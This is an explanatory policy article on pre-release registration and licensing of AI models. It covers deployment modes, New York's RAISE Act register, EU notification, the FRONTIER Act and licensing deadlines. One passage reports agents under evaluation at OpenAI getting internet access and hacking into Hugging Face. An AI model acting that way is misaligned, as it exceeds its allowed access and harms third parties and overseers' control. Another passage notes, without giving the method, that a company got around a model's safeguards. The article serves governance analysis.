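# Registration and licensing of AI models before release, and how the requirements should vary with deployment

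## How models are released and how governments control market entry

Governments can regulate an AI model before its public release through registration or licensing. Registration requires a company to file specified information with a regulator, but the company does not need the regulator's approval. If a license is required, the company may not release the model without one. Governments have long used both for drugs, aircraft, banks and dangerous pathogens. Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted or proposed forms of registration and licensing for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Most of the attention has gone to frontier models, which are the most capable models or close to it.

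An AI model can reach its users in several ways, whereas a drug reaches patients more or less only as a finished product that the manufacturer ships. How a model is released greatly affects what the company and the regulator can do about it afterward.

### One model, four deployment modes

When a company finishes training a frontier model, the result is mostly a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

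The company might offer hosted access, keeping the file on servers it controls and letting people send requests through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software call the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, a developer in this position can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concede that API providers see little of what their customers finally do with a model. For example, a provider can read a request for code but usually cannot see where the code runs.

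A company can instead publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it or recall the copies. Sites where people share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

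A third possibility is to build an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts, with limited supervision of each step. Who holds the weights depends on where the underlying model is kept. Different parties also see different parts of the agent's use. Whoever runs the model can see the text going in and out, whoever operates the agent can see which tools it called, and a bank may see only a customer's account making a payment. Each can cut off something different. The bank can freeze the account, which works even if the agent runs on downloaded weights that no company can switch off.

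Finally, a company can use the model only in its own business, without announcing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines such internal use as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, once the system is past development and doing real work. The company holds the weights, can log everything and can stop using the model at any time. Outsiders get no user reports, press coverage or independent tests. The internal model may also differ from the one later released to customers. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use therefore gives the company the most control and regulators the least information of any release mode. It is also unclear how many laws cover it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*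 (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, though that does not mean a court would read it that way.

### Developer, deployer and host

Often three companies are involved in a release, rather than the one described so far. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on servers and answers requests. The deployer puts it into use, for example a hospital that adds it to its records system. A company that trains a model and offers it in its own chatbot has all three roles. When the weights are open, a cloud company that has never spoken to the developer can host the model for a hospital that has never heard of the developer. A site that only stores the weights for download is a host in a more limited sense, because it can remove the file but can't see what anyone does with it.

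Legislators have to choose which of these parties to bind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) and New York's RAISE Act put duties on developers alone. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, also covered auditors and companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A developer-only law suits hosted access, where the developer is usually also the host, but is harder to apply to open weights because the developer sees less than the other parties of what happens to the model after release.

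The modes can also overlap or follow one another. An agent may call a model through an API or run on downloaded weights, and if it uses downloaded weights, somebody can build it without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. A typical frontier model starts in internal use, then goes to a few testers, then to paying customers, and perhaps later to everyone as a download. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can never close a model once it has made it open.

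A model released to a limited group can become public against its owner's wishes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A regulator that approves a limited release is therefore also judging how well the company protects the weights.

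### From publication duty to emergency order

The table lists five instruments governments can use to control market entry, in rough order of how much they let a regulator hold back before release. The exception is the emergency order, which comes last because a government can use it at any time, whether or not the model ever needed a license.

| Control | What the company must do | What the regulator can stop | What it cannot stop |
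|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Publish documents such as a safety framework | Nothing before release; it can penalize missing or false documents | The release of a model whose documents describe serious risks |
| Registration | File specified information | A release without a filing, if the law forbids one | The release of a properly registered model |
| Notice and waiting period | Notify the regulator and hold the model back for a fixed time | A release before the time is up | A release afterwards, unless it has a separate power to object |
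| License | Wait for permission | Any release it has not approved | The use of copies that people downloaded before it revoked the license |
| Emergency order | Suspend or restrict the model at once | Continued hosted access and further official downloads | The use of copies already downloaded |

The duty to publish is common to current laws. CSIS found four elements in all the frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them. Kwon and Casper note that S.B. 53 has no registration mechanism to identify the developers it covers, so California has to work out for itself who should have published and did not. New York's law is otherwise similar but requires developers to register, which partly solves this problem.

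How much a register can prevent depends on the consequences of not registering. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments ban the deployment of unregistered models and their use by customers. Inadequate or deceptive filings would bring substantial penalties, with removal from the register as the minimum. Removal is quite a strong power because it takes a model off the lawful market, but the ground for it is a bad filing. If the regulator could also remove a model because it thought the model too dangerous, the register would amount to a licensing system.

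A waiting period gives the regulator time to test a model before release. It differs from a license mainly in that the developer can release the model when the period ends, even if the regulator has done nothing. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through unchecked under a waiting period, but hold them up under a licensing system. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body, at $15 million and calls it too small for reliable and systematic assessment. A US executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day review window, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary and short of formal licensing, though critics at the Center for American Progress call the result licensing in practice.

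A government can require a license to deploy a model or a license to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues liken a deployment license to drug approval, where a company may sell only drugs that have passed testing. They think a development license could be a useful complement, because thieves can take a model before its release and companies use models internally before (or instead of) selling them. There are precedents for licensing development. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous biological agents must register, assess security risks and accept inspections. Of the five instruments, only a development license would let a regulator stop internal use before it starts, but it is also the most intrusive because it involves the government in a company's research program.

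The clearest recent example of an emergency order came on June 12, 2026, when the US government used export controls against the developer Anthropic. CSIS describes a directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Third Way, the directive in practice suspended Fable 5 worldwide. The government acted after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials, not after a systematic evaluation. The order took effect because the models were hosted and their provider could turn them off. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the same directive could have stopped little more than further official downloads.

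### Licensing a company or licensing a model

A government that wants to license AI must decide what to license. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could be either the activity or the entity, but don't discuss the choice further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) address the broader question of what should trigger frontier regulation, and argue that it should be the company. They don't say how strict the rules should be, and a license is only one of the requirements their scheme could include.

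Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking more than drug development. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because drug development is slow and nothing the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory normally makes it riskier. Much financial regulation applies to the institution, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. In their view, frontier AI's risks come from the software around a model, several models working together and careless handling of secrets, and a rule about one model's properties would not address most of them.

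They also doubt that a law can pick out the right models. S.B. 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. In September 2024, around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below that threshold. A trigger based on dangerous properties would avoid this problem but create a worse one by giving companies a reason not to look for such properties. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research and development.

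The banking comparison works well for hosted models, because the company's conduct continues to matter after release. It works less well for open weights. Once the weights are public, the company's monitoring and internal controls don't protect anyone who has a copy, so the decision that matters is whether to release that particular model. This is more like selling a drug, except that other people can modify the model after its release. Licensing only the company would leave the release decision to the company, and a spending threshold might miss a developer that spends little but releases an open model close to the frontier. However, a license for each model has to specify which updates make it a new model, and providers update hosted models often. A government could license the company and also require a filing, or a separate permit, for particular releases.

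### The proposals of 2023 and a reporting duty that lapsed

Most of these ideas entered the debate in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI was itself calling for licenses for powerful models. Hadfield and colleagues published their plan that July. They proposed a confidential register of models, with a capability threshold near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Governments knew only what companies chose to tell them, and Hadfield and colleagues wanted to fix that before anyone wrote heavier rules. They acknowledged that a register could later support licensing.

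Gillian Hadfield was also one of the two dozen authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, along with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and some means of making companies comply, such as penalties after the fact or licenses. It was more cautious about licenses than its reputation suggests. It argued that they were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that they might be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

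The United States adopted the reporting part. In Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. These provisions did not give the government power to delay a release. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*,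 2025).

Under that order, a company's duty to report depended on the size of the training run and was the same whether it meant to publish the weights, sell access or keep the model to itself. By contrast, on Kwon and Casper's reading, the government could enforce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, only once a company released a system to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the question of whether some open models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or enjoy exemptions, for instance from reporting. A few cases look easy. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs testing however it reaches people, and a duty to cut off abusive customers makes sense only for a company that can cut them off. For most duties now in law or under discussion, it is harder to tell whether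 they follow from what a model can do or from how it is released.

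## Registration: who files, when and what

A registration law has to settle who files, when, what the filing contains, how much of it the public can see, how the company keeps it current, and what happens if the company doesn't file. A New York statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027 settles all of these questions, with a register that lists companies but contains almost nothing about their models.

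### New York's register of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on the Legislature passing agreed amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

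The text published by the New York State Legislature sets two conditions for having to register. A company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company is a "large frontier developer." Intended compute counts, so the law can cover a company from the day it starts a training run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations. Because the revenue condition uses the previous year's figure, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 doesn't have to file until January 2028, however large its models are.

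A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current "disclosure statement" on file. "Deploy" means making the model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, whether through an API or by publishing the weights. "Develop" and "operate" cover a company that trains or runs a model in the state only for its own use. The duty to register is therefore the same for every deployment mode, provided that some of the activity happens in New York.

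Companies file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that large developers have until January 1 to register. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire only in late September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

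The statement is short. A developer gives the names under which it does business, its main address and the address of each New York office. It names three people the state can contact, in order of priority. It also discloses its owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so the list will often be empty. DIGIT decides the form of the statement and can require other information in it.

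DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. A company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or if the reported information changes materially. It also pays a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the scheme, but the statute doesn't specify what the share is proportional to.

The statutory penalty for failing to register is much smaller than the $1 million fines in the headline of Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid assessment. A company that filed a year late would owe $365,000, or about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company on the register. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for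 a first violation and $3 million for each later one, mainly when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required safety document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. She could perhaps argue that a missing disclosure statement is a required document too. Chip Dispatch reports that the state can bring enforcement actions against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to give specifics. Operating without a filing is unlawful, but the statute doesn't explicitly allow DIGIT to order an unregistered model off the market.

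New York requires developers to disclose nearly all information about their models outside the register. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer publishes a transparency report on its own website, giving the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of its risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators took part. It also publishes a general safety framework and normally sends DIGIT a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. None of these requirements explicitly covers the deployment mode, though a reader might be able to infer from the restrictions on use that the weights are open.

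A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million doesn't have to register, but it must still publish the shorter report and tell DIGIT about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the state hears about an incident first, it has no contact on file for the company. The attorney general's civil penalties under the act also apply only to large developers.

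California provides a fairly clean comparison because its law, S.B. 53, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but has no register. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports in the two states as identical. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, describes S.B. 53 as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check what they disclose. It lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts the law into practice. Once the state had made that choice, a register would make companies declare that they are covered.

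Illinois's law, S.B. 315, also starts in 2027. Chip Dispatch describes it as similar to California's but with independent audits of safety compliance. The audits will give Illinois an outside opinion on whether a company did what it promised. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend. New York's register, which lets the state identify who has filed, is therefore an addition to a common core of published documents.

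### Notification in the EU and the FRONTIER Act

The European Union lists individual models under its AI Act, adopted in 2024. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must notify the European Commission if the model has "high-impact capabilities." The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The company must file within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they generally know before training ends that a model will meet the condition, and the notification can be due months before release.

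US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the three tiers of developers in the July version. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a government-licensed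 verification organization to assess its safeguards on an ongoing basis.

| | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Companies | Models | Companies |
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
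| When due | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will | Left open in the summary |
| What the company files | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Left open in the summary |
| What the public sees | Companies that have filed | Models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets | Companies that have filed |
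| Keeping it current | Every two years, or on a material change or a transfer of the model | The Commission updates the list | Yearly audit of the company; no renewal date in the summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum is a thousand times New York's, but the effect of filing is probably a more important difference. Filing in New York puts a company on a list, while filing in the EU brings a particular model under extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, so a company has a reason to contest it. The AI Act lets the company argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model it was not notified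 of, or one below the compute threshold that it judges equally capable.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models, and the summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. If Congress passed it in that form and kept the register, a company such as OpenAI could have to register with both New York State and the federal government.

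### What should trigger a filing

All these laws use compute somewhere, because a company can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

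Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented company, Larkspur AI. Heron has 400 billion parameters, and Larkspur trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

The first stage of Heron's training uses 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over seven times the EU line but below New York's. Heron passes the EU line about 14% of the way through this stage. Larkspur then spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. The RAISE Act counts later training by the developer, so the total is 1.12 × 10^26 and Heron becomes a frontier model in New York. If Larkspur had planned only the first stage, it would have had nothing to register in New York.

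Compute is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, which had a similar threshold, he wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous," as Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) recounts. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) survey of state legislation cites critics of that bill who feared the threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing small ones trained more efficiently. A developer can make a capable small model by training it on the outputs of a large one, and the RAISE Act's counting rule doesn't mention the large model's compute in that case. A company that trains both models probably has to register anyway because of the large one, but a different company that makes only the small model may never reach the threshold.

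A legislature can let the regulator move the threshold, although Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate companies, warn that this may also be difficult. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold as technology develops. In the July summary of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. That power would relieve ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper, but it wouldn't help the regulator cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

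Company size is easier to check, since accountants already measure revenue, but revenue is a strange proxy for AI risk. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on training and sold $100 million of services would have to register under the July version of the FRONTIER Act but not in New York. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that spent $300 million training one model past 10^26 operations would have to register in New York but not under the Act. Because the federal test requires revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and not have to register. Yet laboratories that avoid selling products until they have something extraordinary are arguably among those a government would most want to know about.

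Capability is the main concern, but a capability trigger discourages companies from testing and comes late. A developer can predict a training run's compute beforehand, but often can't predict what the model will be able to do. The EU classifies models by compute first and then allows corrections. When the Commission designates a model, it can consider benchmark results and reach, and it presumes high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Counting registered users works well for hosted access but poorly for open weights, since people who download a model from a public site may not register with anyone.

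A crude trigger matters less for registration than for licensing. A company that files New York's statement unnecessarily loses some time on paperwork and pays its share of the costs, while one that has to get a license unnecessarily may lose months. This is a reason to make the trigger broad, for example by covering any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, and to let the regulator add companies below both. The case for a broad trigger weakens as the filing gets longer or if registration brings other duties, as notification does in the EU.

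### What a filing could contain

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed plan for a register of models. Gillian Hadfield, one of its four authors, had proposed a national registry in 2023. The paper examines registers in other industries, including the US food and drug registers, the EU's register of chemicals and the national register of products containing nuclear material. The chemicals register covers every substance that a company makes in the EU or imports above one ton a year, and collects safety and toxicology data.

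McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to register each model before public deployment. A filing would cover:

- basic information about the developer, and whether the model is open-source
- the number of parameters, the compute used in each stage of training, the hardware and an outline of the architecture
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security standards that protect the model's key components
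- the developer's evaluations, with their methods and results
- the model's functions, and how the developer monitors it after deployment

New York's statement covers only the developer's identity. McKernon and colleagues tried to limit the burden in other ways. They would group models into families and let a developer maintain full information only for the most capable ones. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. The requirements would be enforced first through customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and then through fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover.

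A single item for open-source status is rather coarse. Ball's draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, offers better categories. It defines a model's "distribution mode" as the way someone provides it, and lists open weights, open source (where the code and training data are also available), hosted inference through an API or user interface, and on-device distribution. Ball would have courts hearing a lawsuit over AI harm consider the distribution mode and who had "material control," meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the setting where the harm occurred. He did not intend the categories for a register, and his draft doesn't create one, but they would work just as well on a registration form. They would need additions for agents and internal use.

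Here is how Heron's entry might look if Larkspur sold API access from March 2027 and published the weights in June. It combines the fields from *AI Model Registries* with Ball's distribution mode, and adds rows for the release date and what the developer can still withdraw. The withdrawal row is similar to a requirement in Ball's draft, under which a large developer would have to state in its safety framework whether and how it can promptly shut down hosted copies.

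| Field | Heron through the API | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and incident contact | Larkspur AI, Albany; phone staffed day and night | Same |
| Size and architecture | 400 billion parameters; transformer, the usual design for language models | Same |
| Training compute | 1.12 × 10^26 operations, of which 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Same |
| Training data | 30 trillion tokens of web text, licensed books and code | Same |
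| Hardware | 20,000 AI chips in two leased data centers | Same |
| Functions | General text and programming | Same |
| Release date | March 1, 2027 | June 1, 2027 |
| Distribution mode | Hosted inference | Open weights |
| Evaluations | Biology and hacking tests with Larkspur's filters running | The same tests without filters, and again after retraining to remove refusals |
| Security of the weights | Encrypted storage; 40 employees have access | None after publication |
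| Monitoring | Automatic screening of requests; account suspensions | Download counts and reports from the public |
| What Larkspur can withdraw | All access, within an hour | Its own download page |

Half of the rows are the same in both columns, so a sensible form would ask for them once. They describe how Larkspur made the model and what it is for. The other half mostly describe what Larkspur can still do about the model after release. An official could most easily make a mistake with the evaluation row. A reassuring result with the filters running is relevant to API customers but shows little about a download, because whoever runs the weights can leave the filters out. If the form had one box for evaluations, Larkspur could truthfully enter the March results and leave out the June ones.

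A register can also go out of date between updates. Suppose Larkspur registered its hosted model on March 1, released the weights in June, and didn't have to confirm its entry until September. For three months, the register would describe a hosted model while copies of the weights spread. Under New York's rules, Larkspur wouldn't have to update its filing at all, because a company refiles only when the information it reported changes materially, and Larkspur never reported how it releases its models. Most entries can wait for a regular update, but a company should report a move to open weights before it happens, because nobody can reverse it. Other changes to a model raise harder questions about refiling, which are discussed later with companies that modify models.

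### Sharing filings among states

Several states now want similar information from the same few companies, so it would make sense for the states to share it. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to "other governmental entities," and doesn't limit these to New York entities. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that states could share the information securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. This is more practical for DIGIT than for an ordinary technology agency because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator.

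Confidentiality may be the obstacle to sharing the reports with other states. The RAISE Act exempts them from New York's public-records law, even after DIGIT has sent them to another body, but New York can't exempt them from another state's records law. DIGIT would need to check, state by state, whether a journalist or competitor could request the documents from the recipient. It may consider trade secrets and national security when deciding what to send, so it could hold back the most sensitive material, though that would make sharing less useful.

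The contact details would be the easiest thing to share. The people a company names must answer inquiries from other governmental entities as well as from DIGIT, but the public list omits their contact details, so an official in Ohio dealing with an incident would first have to get them from New York state. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act took a simpler approach by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports from the federal regulator.

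### Is a register worth having?

McKernon and colleagues give visibility as the first reason for a register. New York's register adds fairly little visibility. Anyone who follows the industry could already name most of the companies that earn over $500 million and train models on this scale, and the interesting information will be in the published reports. The ownership disclosures are new, at least for private companies. A government would learn much more from a register with fields like those in Heron's entry, such as how many models above a given size people can download.

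The case for including a contact is stronger, and it holds even for a very short filing. Narayan describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. OpenAI is easy to find, but another company might not be. During an attack, an official needs someone with the authority to switch off a hosted model or the knowledge to explain what it can do. A contact can't recall a model with open weights, but could still tell defenders which safeguards are missing and which versions are circulating.

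Registration also gives a regulator a basis for enforcement. McKernon and colleagues compare it to company registration, which requires a company to name an agent to receive legal papers so that others can sue it. In their plan for models, the customer check may matter more than fines. A developer abroad with no assets in the country might ignore a fine, but a domestic cloud company that hosts the developer's open model can't as easily ignore a rule against hosting unregistered models. New York has no such rule and requires only developers to register.

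An entry may still be out of date or false. Companies renew only every two years, and each decides for itself whether a change is material enough to refile sooner. Evaluation results go out of date in that time, though names and addresses mostly don't. New York plans some outside scrutiny. Chip Dispatch reports that a new center at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. But that won't reveal a company that undercounts its compute and never files. To find one, a regulator would need evidence from outside the register, such as data center records or a whistleblower. A register is reliable mostly for companies that intend to comply, but it is still useful because most large ones probably do.

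Leaks are a smaller worry in New York than they would be under a fuller scheme, because contact details are about the most sensitive information in the filing. Heron's entry would include a detailed account of how Larkspur protects its weights, which would help a thief, and unredacted biology test results, which might show which model to steal. McKernon and colleagues want the register to be "pragmatically confidential and secure." Collecting less information is safer. A regulator could ask which security standard a company meets and inspect the details on the company's premises, so that a break-in at the agency would expose only the name of the standard.

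Some opponents fear that registration will grow into licensing. The worry is reasonable, and supporters of registers have acknowledged the possibility. McKernon and colleagues rule licensing out of their design, while Ball's draft favors lawsuits for harm rather than "static regulations or licensure." New York is already discussing further requirements. On November 6, 2026, four days before the portal opened, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a follow-up proposal with state-licensed audits, more authority to scrutinize model development and possible limits on computing resources. Hochul had said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch," Spangler reported.

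DIGIT can write rules and require more reporting, but the statute gives it no standard for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Legislature would have to pass a new law to create one. The weak spot is the filing process. No developer may operate without a current statement, the statement must contain everything DIGIT requires, and the statute sets no deadline for DIGIT to accept it. DIGIT could therefore delay a company by repeatedly asking for more documents, without ever refusing it permission. Legislators could prevent this by making a filing effective on the day the company submits it, unless DIGIT identifies a missing item within, say, ten days.

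## When release needs government permission

Unlike New York's register, a license lets a regulator decide that a model is too dangerous to release. In early December 2026, no US statute required a license for a general-purpose model, but three bills before Congress would let the government block a release. Critics say the White House has been running something close to a licensing system since June. China has required public AI services to pass a security assessment since 2023.

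### How an approval works

Suppose Congress passed a licensing law and a fictional developer, Larkspur AI, wanted to sell API access to its model, Heron. Larkspur would file an application that identifies Heron and describes the planned release. The description matters because a permit that named the model but not the deployment mode would arguably also allow Larkspur to release the weights.

As evidence, Larkspur would then give reviewers its own test results and access to the model with and without its filters.

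Third Way, which wants mandatory vetting before release, considers both a government tester and a private one. Under one option, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, would hold back unsafe models. Under the other, a new kind of private auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), would do the testing.

Whoever does the testing needs a standard to compare the results with, for instance that Heron gives a novice no more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does. The regulator then has to decide by a deadline. It can approve the release, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as keeping the model hosted or limiting it to vetted customers for three months. If it refuses, Larkspur can appeal. The law has to settle whether Heron stays off the market during the appeal, and whether Larkspur must prove that the model is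 safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.

Leaving out one of these parts can change the system completely. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 bill mentioned earlier, has an application, a tester and a fine, but seemingly no pass mark. The Department of Energy would attack models with the methods that real adversaries might use, then give developers a formal report on the risks. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer could not release a covered model, even as open source, without complying with the program, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But compliance is what lifts the ban, so a developer could apparently take part, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway.

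### When the regulator is late

A deadline for the regulator's decision has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. A missed deadline can count either as approval, which lets the company release the model, or as refusal, which keeps it off the market.

Suppose the law gives the agency 30 days to decide on an application, each review takes the full 30 days, and the agency has enough staff for two reviews at a time. Five companies apply on March 1. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts about five frontier laboratories in the United States. On March 31 the agency finishes two reviews. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, the other three models are released that day untested. If the law treats it as refusal, the three companies have to reapply. Assuming they do so at once and keep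 their places in the queue, the agency finishes two more reviews on April 30 and the last on May 30. The fifth company then waits 90 days, even if the agency finds nothing wrong with its model.

One blueprint lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the gate in this blueprint "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity."

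If an application is approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, an agency that is running late has a reason to refuse on weak grounds, or to declare the application incomplete and restart the clock. If the application is instead refused automatically, a cautious official can avoid blame by doing nothing, and the company has no written reasons to challenge. Legislators can limit both problems by allowing only one extension of fixed length and by treating a missed deadline as a decision that a court can review.

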